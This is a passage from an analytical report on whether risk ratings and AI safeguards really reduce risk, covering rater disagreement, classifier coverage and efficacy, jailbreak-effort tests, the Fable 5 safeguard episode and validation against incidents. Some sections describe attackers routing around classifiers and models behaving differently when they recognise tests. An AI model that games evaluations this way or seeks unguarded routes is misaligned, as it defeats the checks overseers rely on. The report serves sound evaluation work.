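A misreading of that size would change a risk rating. In the probability bands of Australia's 2024 pilot, a chance below 10% is "rare" or "unlikely", while 41% is "possible". If an officer interpreted "very unlikely" in an expert's memo as the average member of the public does, they would choose a likelihood one or two levels too high. If the expert then wrote "5%" instead in the next memo, the rating could fall even though the expert's opinion had not changed.

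Numbers in the text help only partly. Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the research for SciDev.Net, write that only 40% of people gave percentages matching the IPCC's definitions even when they could see the figures. Budescu suggested that some readers' own opinions about the climate influenced their answers. An official's belief in a project could similarly influence how they interpret an expert's warning. Budescu's team nevertheless proposed printing the numbers beside the words. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), on similar definitions for American intelligence reports, notes that people often ignore guidelines that only accompany a text.

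### Severity scores for software flaws

The participants in the IPCC research were members of the public reading other people's judgements. Security analysts who use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) are closer to risk raters. To grade a software flaw, an analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attack needs help from a user. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a label from "none" to "critical". The score describes severity, and its publisher warns against using it to measure risk. Different analysts are meant to give the same flaw the same score.

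In practice, people often score the same flaw differently the second time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of these people gave a different severity label. The 68% is a share of people, each of whom scored several flaws. If it includes everyone who changed at least one of four labels, and all labels were equally likely to change, then about one label in four changed. The survey deliberately concentrated on questions that experienced users found troublesome, so scores might be steadier for an ordinary mix of flaws.

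Different analysts also disagree. In an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, summarised by Wunder and colleagues, 38% of evaluations differed in severity level from the US National Vulnerability Database. Hiring more experienced analysts may not solve the problem, because Wunder and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on the scoring system, especially its ambiguous questions, than on an analyst's experience or knowledge of the documentation. About 30% of their participants had never read the documentation. Of all participants, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

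Agreement in *Beyond the Mandate* was much higher, although its raters answered questions from a newer version of CVSS. They had practised on two examples, shared the same assumptions about each threat's technical set-up, and rated each threat only once. Few of the threats in the full catalogue reached the "high" level, so the labels had less room to differ.

### Agreement on AI risks

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to measure how consistently people rate AI risks, and those available cover narrow tasks. They do not show how often officials or company staff would give an unchanged AI system a different rating.

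*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports how three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people in distress. They rated the responses after a 90-minute training session, using a five-point scale with written descriptions. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity, where 1 would be perfect. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one level, a reliability of 0.16 would put the smallest detectable change at about 2.5 levels when a different psychiatrist made the second rating.

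The choice of cases may partly explain this poor result. One psychiatrist's average rating was above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm questions, so that person's ratings cannot have varied much, and low variation lowers the statistic. But the psychiatrists did disagree, and they disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention disorders, where a mistake would usually matter less.

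The disagreement was also systematic. Across all eight questions, the most generous psychiatrist scored 0.55 points higher on average than the strictest. The gap was 1.69 points on the question of whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. In interviews, the strictest psychiatrist said a chatbot had to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the most generous one only required it to suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy.

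Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging cannot resolve such differences, since the average may match nobody's clinical judgement. A revised rating should still come from the same raters as the original, though. If one psychiatrist is always half a point stricter than another, the half point cancels out when the same person rates both versions of the chatbot, but if the more generous psychiatrist rates the first version and the stricter one rates the second, the difference between them looks like a change in the chatbot.

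The psychiatrists also barely distinguished likelihood from severity, as their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91. A risk matrix depends on that distinction. If officers also fail to separate the two, a mitigation that only makes a harm less likely could lead them to lower the severity level too, and the matrix would then count one improvement twice.

Disagreement between raters can hide a difference even in a planned comparison. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared AI agents with and without added skills on a task in lung cancer research. The average quality scores of the two kinds of agent differed by 0.39 points, but the two expert raters differed from each other by 0.67 points on average. When non-experts rated how risky the output seemed, their reliability was 0.45, higher than the psychiatrists' but too low for one person to detect a one-level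 change.

### The MIT survey of 24 AI risks

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed a much larger group, 272 experts, about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts could read one another's answers and revise their own.

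They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carried on as before and one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For all 24 risks, average severity was between 0.36 and 0.53 levels lower in the second scenario. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of catastrophe was about ten percentage points lower, at 12%.

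Four raters with a reliability of 0.6 could not detect a fall of half a level, but even the smallest panel in the survey, with 34 experts, could detect a fall of about 0.3 levels if the experts' errors were independent. Saeri and colleagues found that all 24 reductions were statistically significant. However, the experts knew which scenario included mitigation efforts, and each had to imagine those efforts rather than observe them. The survey therefore measured, fairly precisely, how much the experts expected mitigations to help. An official who lowers a rating because of planned controls is making the same kind of judgement, but with far fewer raters to average out the errors.

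The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but their opinions about the probability of catastrophe varied widely. The published averages don't show this disagreement. A chart from MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the survey, shows the average number of points for each level of harm, so two experts who gave catastrophe 0 and 40 points would look the same as two who each gave it 20. The confidence intervals, such as 17% to 26% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, measure uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion.

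The order of the risks is fragile too. The top five averages lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so a difference of 0.05 levels could move a risk from first place to fifth in a repeat of the survey.

The experts also judged how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, and they agreed much more at the top of the scale than in the middle. They reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Some of this gap follows from the definition of consensus, which required over 60% of experts to choose the median answer. When the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, which is already close to that threshold. Still, readers have some reason to be more careful with labels such as "medium", where lowered ratings often end up.

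### Blind re-rating

Someone who knows that a team has spent months on a mitigation may expect to see a lower risk, and so find one. Surveys of a developer's own staff are open to this problem, and METR has criticised one such survey at Anthropic. In blind re-rating, the raters do not know whether the evidence in front of them comes from before or after the mitigation. For the disability allowance chatbot, it could work like this:

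1. A person who will not rate anything collects 100 of the chatbot's answers from before the department introduced human review and 100 that reached the public afterwards.
2. The same person removes dates and any sign of the review, and shuffles the answers.
3. Some answers go in twice, to show how often a rater contradicts an earlier judgement.
4. The raters judge each answer separately, without knowing the earlier rating or which rating the department needs for the launch.
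5. The raters then guess which period each answer came from. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.
6. The organiser reveals the periods and compares the two sets of scores.

Similarly, the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did not know which of four AI models had written each response. A developer could adapt this method by mixing responses from a model with and without its new safeguards.

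However, blinding is often impractical. A mitigation may be obvious from the evidence, as when a model starts refusing requests it used to answer. The few people qualified to judge a biological weapons risk may have helped design the safeguards, or may recognise a well-known model. And some mitigations, such as restricting a model to vetted customers, don't change its output, so raters must be told about them to estimate the risk.

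An organisation can then hide only the previous label and the release deadline from the raters, or bring in raters from outside the project. It can also split the work between two groups. The first measures what the mitigation does, for instance how many errors the chatbot's reviewers catch, and reports only the resulting error rate. The second turns that rate into a likelihood level without knowing whether it describes the chatbot before or after the change.

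## Measuring what the mitigation does

In the chatbot example, the officer lowered the likelihood from "likely" to "unlikely" because staff would probably catch most errors, but nobody had measured how many they catch. To judge whether the risk fell, a reader needs such a figure and needs to know whether it came from a test or from someone's expectations.

### Assumed reductions

Some published methods assume that every mitigation works. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) describes how a panel of experts can manage the risks of AI systems in healthcare. The experts judge each risk's likelihood and severity, and a formula combines them into a value q between 0 and 1. The paper defines a mitigation as an operation that replaces q with q − ε, where ε > 0, so by definition no mitigation can fail.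 If a hospital installed an alarm that its nurses ignored, the experts would have to lower q anyway or stop calling the alarm a mitigation.

The definition suits the paper's purpose of calculating the highest risk values that would still satisfy a set of ethical requirements. Brayé and colleagues tested three programs on 810 randomly generated problems of this type. The method can give experts a target, but they would need evidence from the hospital to know whether the alarm meets it.

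BenchRisk, a scoring system for the benchmarks that people use to compare AI models, relies on expert estimates instead. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 mitigations. Every failure starts with a likelihood of 1.0, and a benchmark earns points for each mitigation its makers adopt. For example, a developer who can run a benchmark without limit might tune a model to it. The experts gave this failure a severity of 0.8, so its starting risk is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8. They estimated that restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points.

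The 70% is an opinion, and McGregor and colleagues invite others to help revise such estimates. A high score shows that a benchmark's makers have adopted many precautions, or claim to have, since BenchRisk does not require evidence. The score does not measure how much less often the benchmark misleads people. Scorers can also disagree about whether a precaution is present. When five of the paper's authors separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 mitigations, with a kappa of 0.53.

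BenchRisk also multiplies the effects of mitigations, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. This is right only if the mitigations fail independently. If two classifiers each miss half of all dangerous requests and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the requests get past both. But if the company trained both on the same examples and they miss the same requests, half get through, as many as with one classifier. AI developers commonly combine safeguards in layers, so it matters whether the layers have been tested together.

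### Coverage and efficacy

A safeguard can fail because it misses a harmful attempt or because the attempt never meets it. Efficacy is the share of harmful attempts that it stops where it is running, and coverage is the share that meet it at all. If every attempt would do the same harm, then

remaining share of risk = 1 − coverage × efficacy

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts to misuse a model, and a classifier with 99% efficacy covers 95% of them. It checks 9,500 attempts and stops 9,405. Of the 595 that get through, the classifier missed 95 and did not check the other 500. About 6% of the risk remains, which is about a 17-fold reduction. A reader who saw only the 99% figure might expect a 100-fold reduction.

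| Coverage | 90% efficacy | 99% efficacy | 99.9% efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10-fold reduction | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 95% | 7-fold | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 80% | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |

At 95% coverage, cutting the classifier's misses by 90% improves the reduction only from 17-fold to 20-fold, so the company would do better to close the gaps in coverage.

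Attackers can also look for routes to the model where the classifier does not run. If they send half their attempts through such a route, coverage falls to 50% and the reduction falls to about twofold, even though the classifier still stops 99% of what it checks. A company therefore cannot measure coverage by the share of traffic it protects. A safeguard might check 99% of all requests and still miss most of the harmful ones, if the people who send them prefer the unprotected 1%.

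How well a safeguard works depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' own tests of one class of attack. If the ten attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A developer could therefore report that its safeguard blocks 93% of attempts, even though about half of sophisticated attackers would get past it if they had ten attempts.

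Two further quantities can offset the reduction. A company that trusts its new safeguard may open the model to more customers, so that criminals make more attempts, and the safeguard may create harms of its own. The fuller calculation is

new risk ÷ old risk = growth in attempts × (1 − coverage × efficacy) + new harms as a share of the old risk

If attempts triple, the remaining 6% of the original risk becomes 18%. If the classifier also blocks urgent medical questions, and the resulting harm equals 10% of the original risk, the total is 28%, so the reduction is less than fourfold rather than 17-fold. Brayé and colleagues accept that a mitigation can introduce new risks, but they leave these to the next phase of the assessment, so the value of the original risk falls even if the mitigation creates new ones.

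### Testing with and without the mitigation

The most direct way to measure efficacy is to give the same system the same harmful inputs with the mitigation on and off. For the chatbot, the department could insert 200 misstated rules into the answers that staff review. Suppose staff catch 150 of them (75%), and one answer in ten goes out unread on busy days. On those days, 32.5% of misstated rules would still go out (1 − 0.9 × 0.75).

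The formula applies to the expected number of incidents, but the official rated the chance of at least one. The earlier example put that chance at 75% a year without review. If incidents occur independently, this means an average of about 1.4 incidents a year. Review would reduce the average to 0.45, which gives a 36% chance of at least one. That falls in the Australian pilot's "possible" band, and the matrix still gives a "high" rating for a major harm. The reviewers would have to catch about 83% of the errors they read before the officer could justify "unlikely" and the "medium" rating.

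Researchers use the same design for safeguards inside AI models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether developers can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge by removing text on certain subjects from its training data. The paper describes several models trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and finds that filtering was an effective way to minimise a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. Training a model twice is expensive, but it separates the effect of the filter from other differences between two products.

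A good result in such a test may not hold after somebody modifies the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, assessed data filtering for openly available protein models and in October 2026 described it as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against later modification. A low risk rating based on the method's effectiveness and selectivity would suit a model that stays on the developer's computers better than one that anybody can download and alter.

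Testing can show that a plausible safeguard does not work. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether software barriers could stop AI agents from helping non-experts use biological design tools, and found them ineffective against current agents. An official who had counted these barriers as a planned mitigation would have lowered the risk rating without any real reduction in risk.

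### Adversarial testing and the effort it takes

Testing a mitigation on a fixed set of harmful requests can overstate how well it works, because real attackers change their requests until something works. Independent testers imitate attackers and often report how much effort they needed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required to jailbreak two models, released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's testers went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. Every system they tested remained vulnerable in some way.

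This is good evidence that the safeguards improved, but it doesn't mean that risk fell 40-fold. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, of whom 80 would spend ten minutes on it and 20 would spend a working day. If the time required rises from ten minutes to nearly seven hours, the number who succeed falls from 100 to 20, a fivefold reduction. If all 100 were patient professionals, the number would hardly fall. If the first person to succeed publishes the method, the others can skip most of the work.

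Protection also varies between categories of misuse within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, the speaker said that a jailbreak took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The longer time supports a lower risk rating only for the biological category.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to turn effort into an estimate of risk:

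1. The developer estimates the existing risk without its AI assistant, from how much time it takes to cause the harm and how many people would be willing to spend it.
2. It estimates the risk with the assistant available, and uses the test results to work out how far the safeguards lower it.
3. It subtracts the first estimate from the second. The difference is the assistant's marginal risk.

Suppose an attack would succeed 10 times a year without the assistant, 30 times with an unprotected assistant and 12 times with a protected one. The safeguards cut the marginal risk, meaning the successful attacks the assistant adds, from 20 a year to 2, or tenfold. The absolute risk falls from 30 to 12, or 2.5-fold. Both figures are correct, so a developer that claims a tenfold reduction should say which risk it means. The estimate of how much time criminals would spend is still a judgement, because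 testing the safeguards provides no evidence about it.

How much a safeguard reduces attacks also depends on how cheaply attackers can jailbreak other models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, which ran the test, found that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Criminals who cannot afford that may turn to a model that is cheaper to jailbreak, in which case stronger safeguards at one company reduce that company's contribution to attacks more than they reduce the total number of attacks.

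The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of one kind of success. Other tests of the same model are less reassuring. AI4I's *a red team study of anthropic fable 5 opus 4 8 models* (2026), from an Italian research institute, found that at worst 6.1% of harmful aims succeeded with Fable 5, compared with 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. A panel confirmed 702 harmful answers from Fable 5. Both findings can be true because a model can resist every attempt at a universal jailbreak and still answer some individual requests it should refuse. Neither result gives the likelihood of a catastrophe, which also depends on how useful the answers were and to whom.

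### Audits and repeated tests

None of these tests shows where a safeguard is running. An auditor can find out by listing every route to the model, including websites, partner services and staff accounts, and using each route to send harmless requests that should trigger the safeguard. If 300 randomly chosen requests on a route all trigger it, the auditor can be 95% confident that the safeguard misses fewer than about 1% of such requests on that route. Such an audit could have found the contractor traffic that ran without Anthropic's filters. It can't find a route missing from the list, so the list should draw on network records as well as the team that built the safeguard.

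The results also go out of date. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI companies' safety arguments with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They count continued evaluation after release among the most basic principles of safety engineering. A sensible schedule for an AI safeguard would repeat the adversarial tests at fixed intervals and after every change to the model, the safeguard or the group of people with access. Testers should keep some of the original attempts so that the results are comparable, and add new ones because the developer may have trained the safeguard on the old ones.

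### The classifier added to Claude Fable 5

A block rate that Anthropic published in June 2026 shows how much a single percentage can leave out. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities for the researchers and, in one case, demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic suspended both models and trained a new classifier. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that in over 99% of cases the new classifier blocks the specific technique the researchers used.

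The figure covers only one technique. If that technique had accounted for a tenth of all successful misuse, the classifier would remove just under a tenth of the total, provided nobody switched to another technique. Anthropic also doesn't give the block rate before the change. If the old safeguards had stopped half of these requests, the share that got through fell more than fiftyfold, to below 1%, but if they had stopped 90%, the drop could be little more than tenfold. The statement also omits the number of cases and how much they differed from the classifier's training cases.

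Even a perfect block might have prevented little harm. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It described the behaviour as routine defensive work that its safeguards block as a precaution. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, so some users may get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request too.

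Mythos 5 shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, so coverage has to be considered separately. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations, which is a different mitigation from the classifier. The company also acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. This outside opinion is reassuring, but without figures a reader cannot use it to calculate a reduction.

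Anthropic changed the safeguards again in August, when it retrained the biology classifier that had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous content, but did not say how often. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Both changes help users and may not increase the risk. But Fable 5.1 permits some of the behaviour that the June classifier was meant to block, so readers can't assume that the 99% figure still applies.

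### A direct measurement of harm to be prevented

Block rates measure what a model refuses to say. Researchers can measure how much its answers would help someone by giving people a practical task with and without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the laboratory production of a virus. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

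The trial ran with the AI companies' safety classifiers off, so it estimates how much help a safeguard could remove but does not test one. If the models gave novices no useful help, even a classifier that blocked every question could not have reduced the risk from novices.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

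Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the central estimate, a safeguard that removed all the help would cut novices' success by about 30%. At the upper end it would cut it by about 62%, and at the lower end, where AI hinders novices, it would increase their success. Officials relying on this trial could therefore assume in good faith that the safeguard has a large benefit, a modest one or none.

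Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, and the difference in growing cells was not quite statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 1.4 times that rate would need roughly 1,600 people in each group. Few organisations could afford this, and by the time they finished, newer models would have replaced the ones they tested. Hong and colleagues warn that their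 results, from models available in mid-2025, may not show the worst that the most advanced models could do.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests of a model's behaviour are also less reliable if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for the ability to recognise tests, points out that the error can go in either direction. A model might behave well because it has detected the test, or badly because it has detected that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

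*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found an example of the first kind. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suppose these percentages hold generally, and a developer's new training makes the model better at spotting tests but leaves its behaviour with real users unchanged. If the model spots 10% of tests before the training and 80% afterwards, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour falls from 37.5% to 27%. The developer would credit the training with a reduction of more than a quarter, although users would be no safer. Testing the same model with and without the training would not reveal the mistake, because the training also changed how often the model spots tests.

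Researchers disagree about how large this effect is. The difference in *SayDo* could arise because the most obviously dangerous tasks both look like tests and provoke refusals. The study also found no systematic influence on outcomes. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research that links models saying they are being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites stronger evidence of a causal effect, from experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's behaviour changes little when it says it is being tested. The size and direction of the effect probably depend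 on the model and the task, so a developer cannot correct its results with a standard adjustment.

Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention its suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how AISI compared two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When AISI asked them after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. A reader who saw only the unprompted rates would wrongly conclude that the newer model was easier to test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

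The problem is most serious for training that teaches a model to refuse or to behave honestly, because the test then measures the model's own behaviour. A separate classifier that reads each request should block the same text whether or not the main model suspects a test, and limits on who may use a model do not depend on its behaviour.

Developers can look for signs of the problem by comparing how often a model states that it is in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. A much higher rate in the evaluations would suggest that they look artificial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a model called Beam. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, which bears most directly on whether Beam's safeguards work. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

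## Checking ratings against incidents and other outcomes

Once an AI system is in use, people can check its rating against incidents and other outcomes. Ratings have predictive validity if they help to predict harm. Systems with higher ratings should then cause the specified harm more often, and a system whose rating has fallen should cause it less often than before.

Suppose a government records the residual ratings of 350 AI systems and counts the harms a year later:

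| Rating at the start | Systems | Systems that caused the harm within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Medium | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| High | 50 | 12 (24%) |

These ratings put the systems in the right order. Officials then add mitigations to 20 of the "high" systems and lower their ratings to "medium". About two of the 20 should cause the harm in the following year if the new label is right, and about five if the mitigations did nothing. Five or more would be a good reason to doubt the lower ratings, because 20 systems correctly rated "medium" would produce that many only about 2% of the time.

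The comparison has to account for exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm. If a chatbot makes 10 harmful errors in 100,000 conversations one year and 15 in 300,000 the next, its error rate has halved, and a mitigation may well be the reason. But the annual risk has grown, because more people receive harmful answers.

A correct rating can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a department responds to a "high" inherent rating by hiring reviewers who catch nearly every error, few harms will follow. Outcomes therefore test residual ratings more directly than inherent ones.

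### When incidents are rare

Most organisations have far fewer incidents to count. Suppose incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ per system per year. The chance of seeing none in T system-years is e^(−λT), where 20 system-years could mean 20 systems running for one year or one system running for 20. The highest rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

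e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ T

With no incidents in 20 system-years, the rate could still be 0.15 incidents a year. At that rate, a system has a 14% chance of at least one incident in any year, which the Australian pilot would have called "unlikely". The department would need about 58 system-years without an incident to justify "rare", which means a chance of less than 5%. For a harm that is supposed to happen less than once in 10,000 years, it would need 30,000 system-years without an incident.

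A short record without incidents is therefore weak evidence of a low incident rate. Suppose a reader thinks a system's rate is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.015 incidents a year. One year without an incident raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 53%. Twenty such years would raise it to 94%.

Comparing two periods is even harder. If the incident rate has not changed and both periods have equal exposure, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. If a chatbot had three incidents in the year before a mitigation and none in the year after, chance alone would produce that split one time in eight.

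If the rate really halves, a third of all the incidents should fall in the second period instead of half of them. The usual formula for telling a third from a half gives the total number of incidents needed:

n = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅓ × ⅔)) ÷ (½ − ⅓)]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real halving. About 45 of the 68 incidents would come before the mitigation and 23 after it. The disability allowance chatbot, with its 1.4 incidents a year before human review, would need to run for about 32 years in each period. Larger reductions take fewer incidents:

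| Real fall in the incident rate | Total incidents needed in two equal periods |
|---|---|
| One fifth | About 630 |
| Half | About 68 |
| Three quarters | About 20 |
| Nine tenths | About 9 |

If each level on a scale spans a tenfold range, a correct two-level fall means a reduction of at least tenfold, which nine incidents might be enough to confirm. But about eight of them would have to happen before the mitigation, and if the incidents were catastrophes, any organisation would act before that many had occurred.

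### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies have enough outcomes to test their ratings properly. They grade borrowers from AAA, the safest, down to C, based on how likely the borrowers are to default, or fail to repay as promised. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) compares companies' grades at the start of each year from 1981 to 2024 with defaults during that year.

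| Grade at the start of the year | Average share defaulting within the year | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

On average, default rates rise with every step down the table, and from BBB downwards each step multiplies the rate by four to nine. S&P summarises how well its ratings rank companies with the Gini ratio, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and about zero for one no better than chance. Its weighted average is 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven. S&P often downgrades companies as they get into trouble, which raises the one-year figure. The median defaulter was rated B+ seven years before default and CCC about a month before. KBRA, another rating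 agency, found a similar order in its own ratings in its *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026). Over ten years, its riskier "non-investment grade" borrowers defaulted nearly 18 times as often as the rest.

Although the order is reliable, the default rate behind each grade varies greatly. In 2007, 0.25% of B companies defaulted, compared with 13.84% in 1991. A company that improved from B at the start of 2007 to BB a year later moved from a group with a 0.25% default rate to one with a rate of 0.82%. The risk more than tripled despite the better grade, because the financial crisis had made almost every borrower riskier. The new grade was still right relative to other companies, since 4.09% of B companies defaulted in 2008. S&P describes its ratings as a view of the rank order of default risk, so a better grade describes a company's position among borrowers. Judging whether the company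 itself has become safer also requires its probability of default.

Banks attach probabilities of default to their internal grades, so they can also check whether companies default as often as predicted. Global Credit Data's *Large Corporates PD and Default Rate Report 2025* (2025) compares predicted probabilities with actual default rates for 87,461 large companies, using ratings from more than 50 banks.

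Before 2008, credit ratings badly understated the risk of structured finance. Banks pooled thousands of loans, often American mortgages, and sold securities that gave some investors first claim on the repayments. Rating agencies gave many of these securities AAA grades, using models that underestimated how many borrowers might default together if house prices fell across the country. When prices did fall, many AAA securities lost money, and the agencies sharply downgraded many more. The agencies also had a reason to be generous, because the firms selling the securities paid their fees.

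No AAA company in S&P's corporate study defaulted in 2008 or in any other year, but investors who relied on the same letter grades for mortgage securities were misled. An organisation with a good record of rating one kind of AI system, such as chatbots that answer questions, could likewise be wrong about agents that act on their own.

### Severity scores and real attacks

Ratings did less well when tested in software security. Many organisations use CVSS severity scores to decide which flaws to repair first, and researchers can compare the scores with records of which flaws attackers later exploited.

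Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* draws on 237,687 published flaws. An organisation that fixed the flaws with CVSS scores of 9 or more would have covered 37% of the exploited ones. With the same amount of work, it could have covered 93% by following the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

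This comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, which is not meant to predict attacks. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* explains that a flaw that scores 9.8 but that nobody exploits is a very different problem from one that scores 7.2 and that attackers are already using. An organisation that overlooks this difference may fix a "critical" flaw that nobody was exploiting and report a larger reduction in risk than it achieved.

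Tests of predictive validity must also use the score as it stood before the outcome. In Cyentia's data, 80% of the exploited flaws had an EPSS probability of at least 10%. Security researchers at the blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) instead checked the scores defenders would have had when making their decisions, for 245 flaws that the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Only about a fifth of these flaws met the 10% threshold, and about 17% had no score yet. The two analyses cover different flaws, but timing probably explains much of the gap, because EPSS scores rise as evidence of attacks appears. AI developers could similarly make their ratings look more predictive than they were by raising a rating after an incident and later citing the raised rating as a successful prediction.

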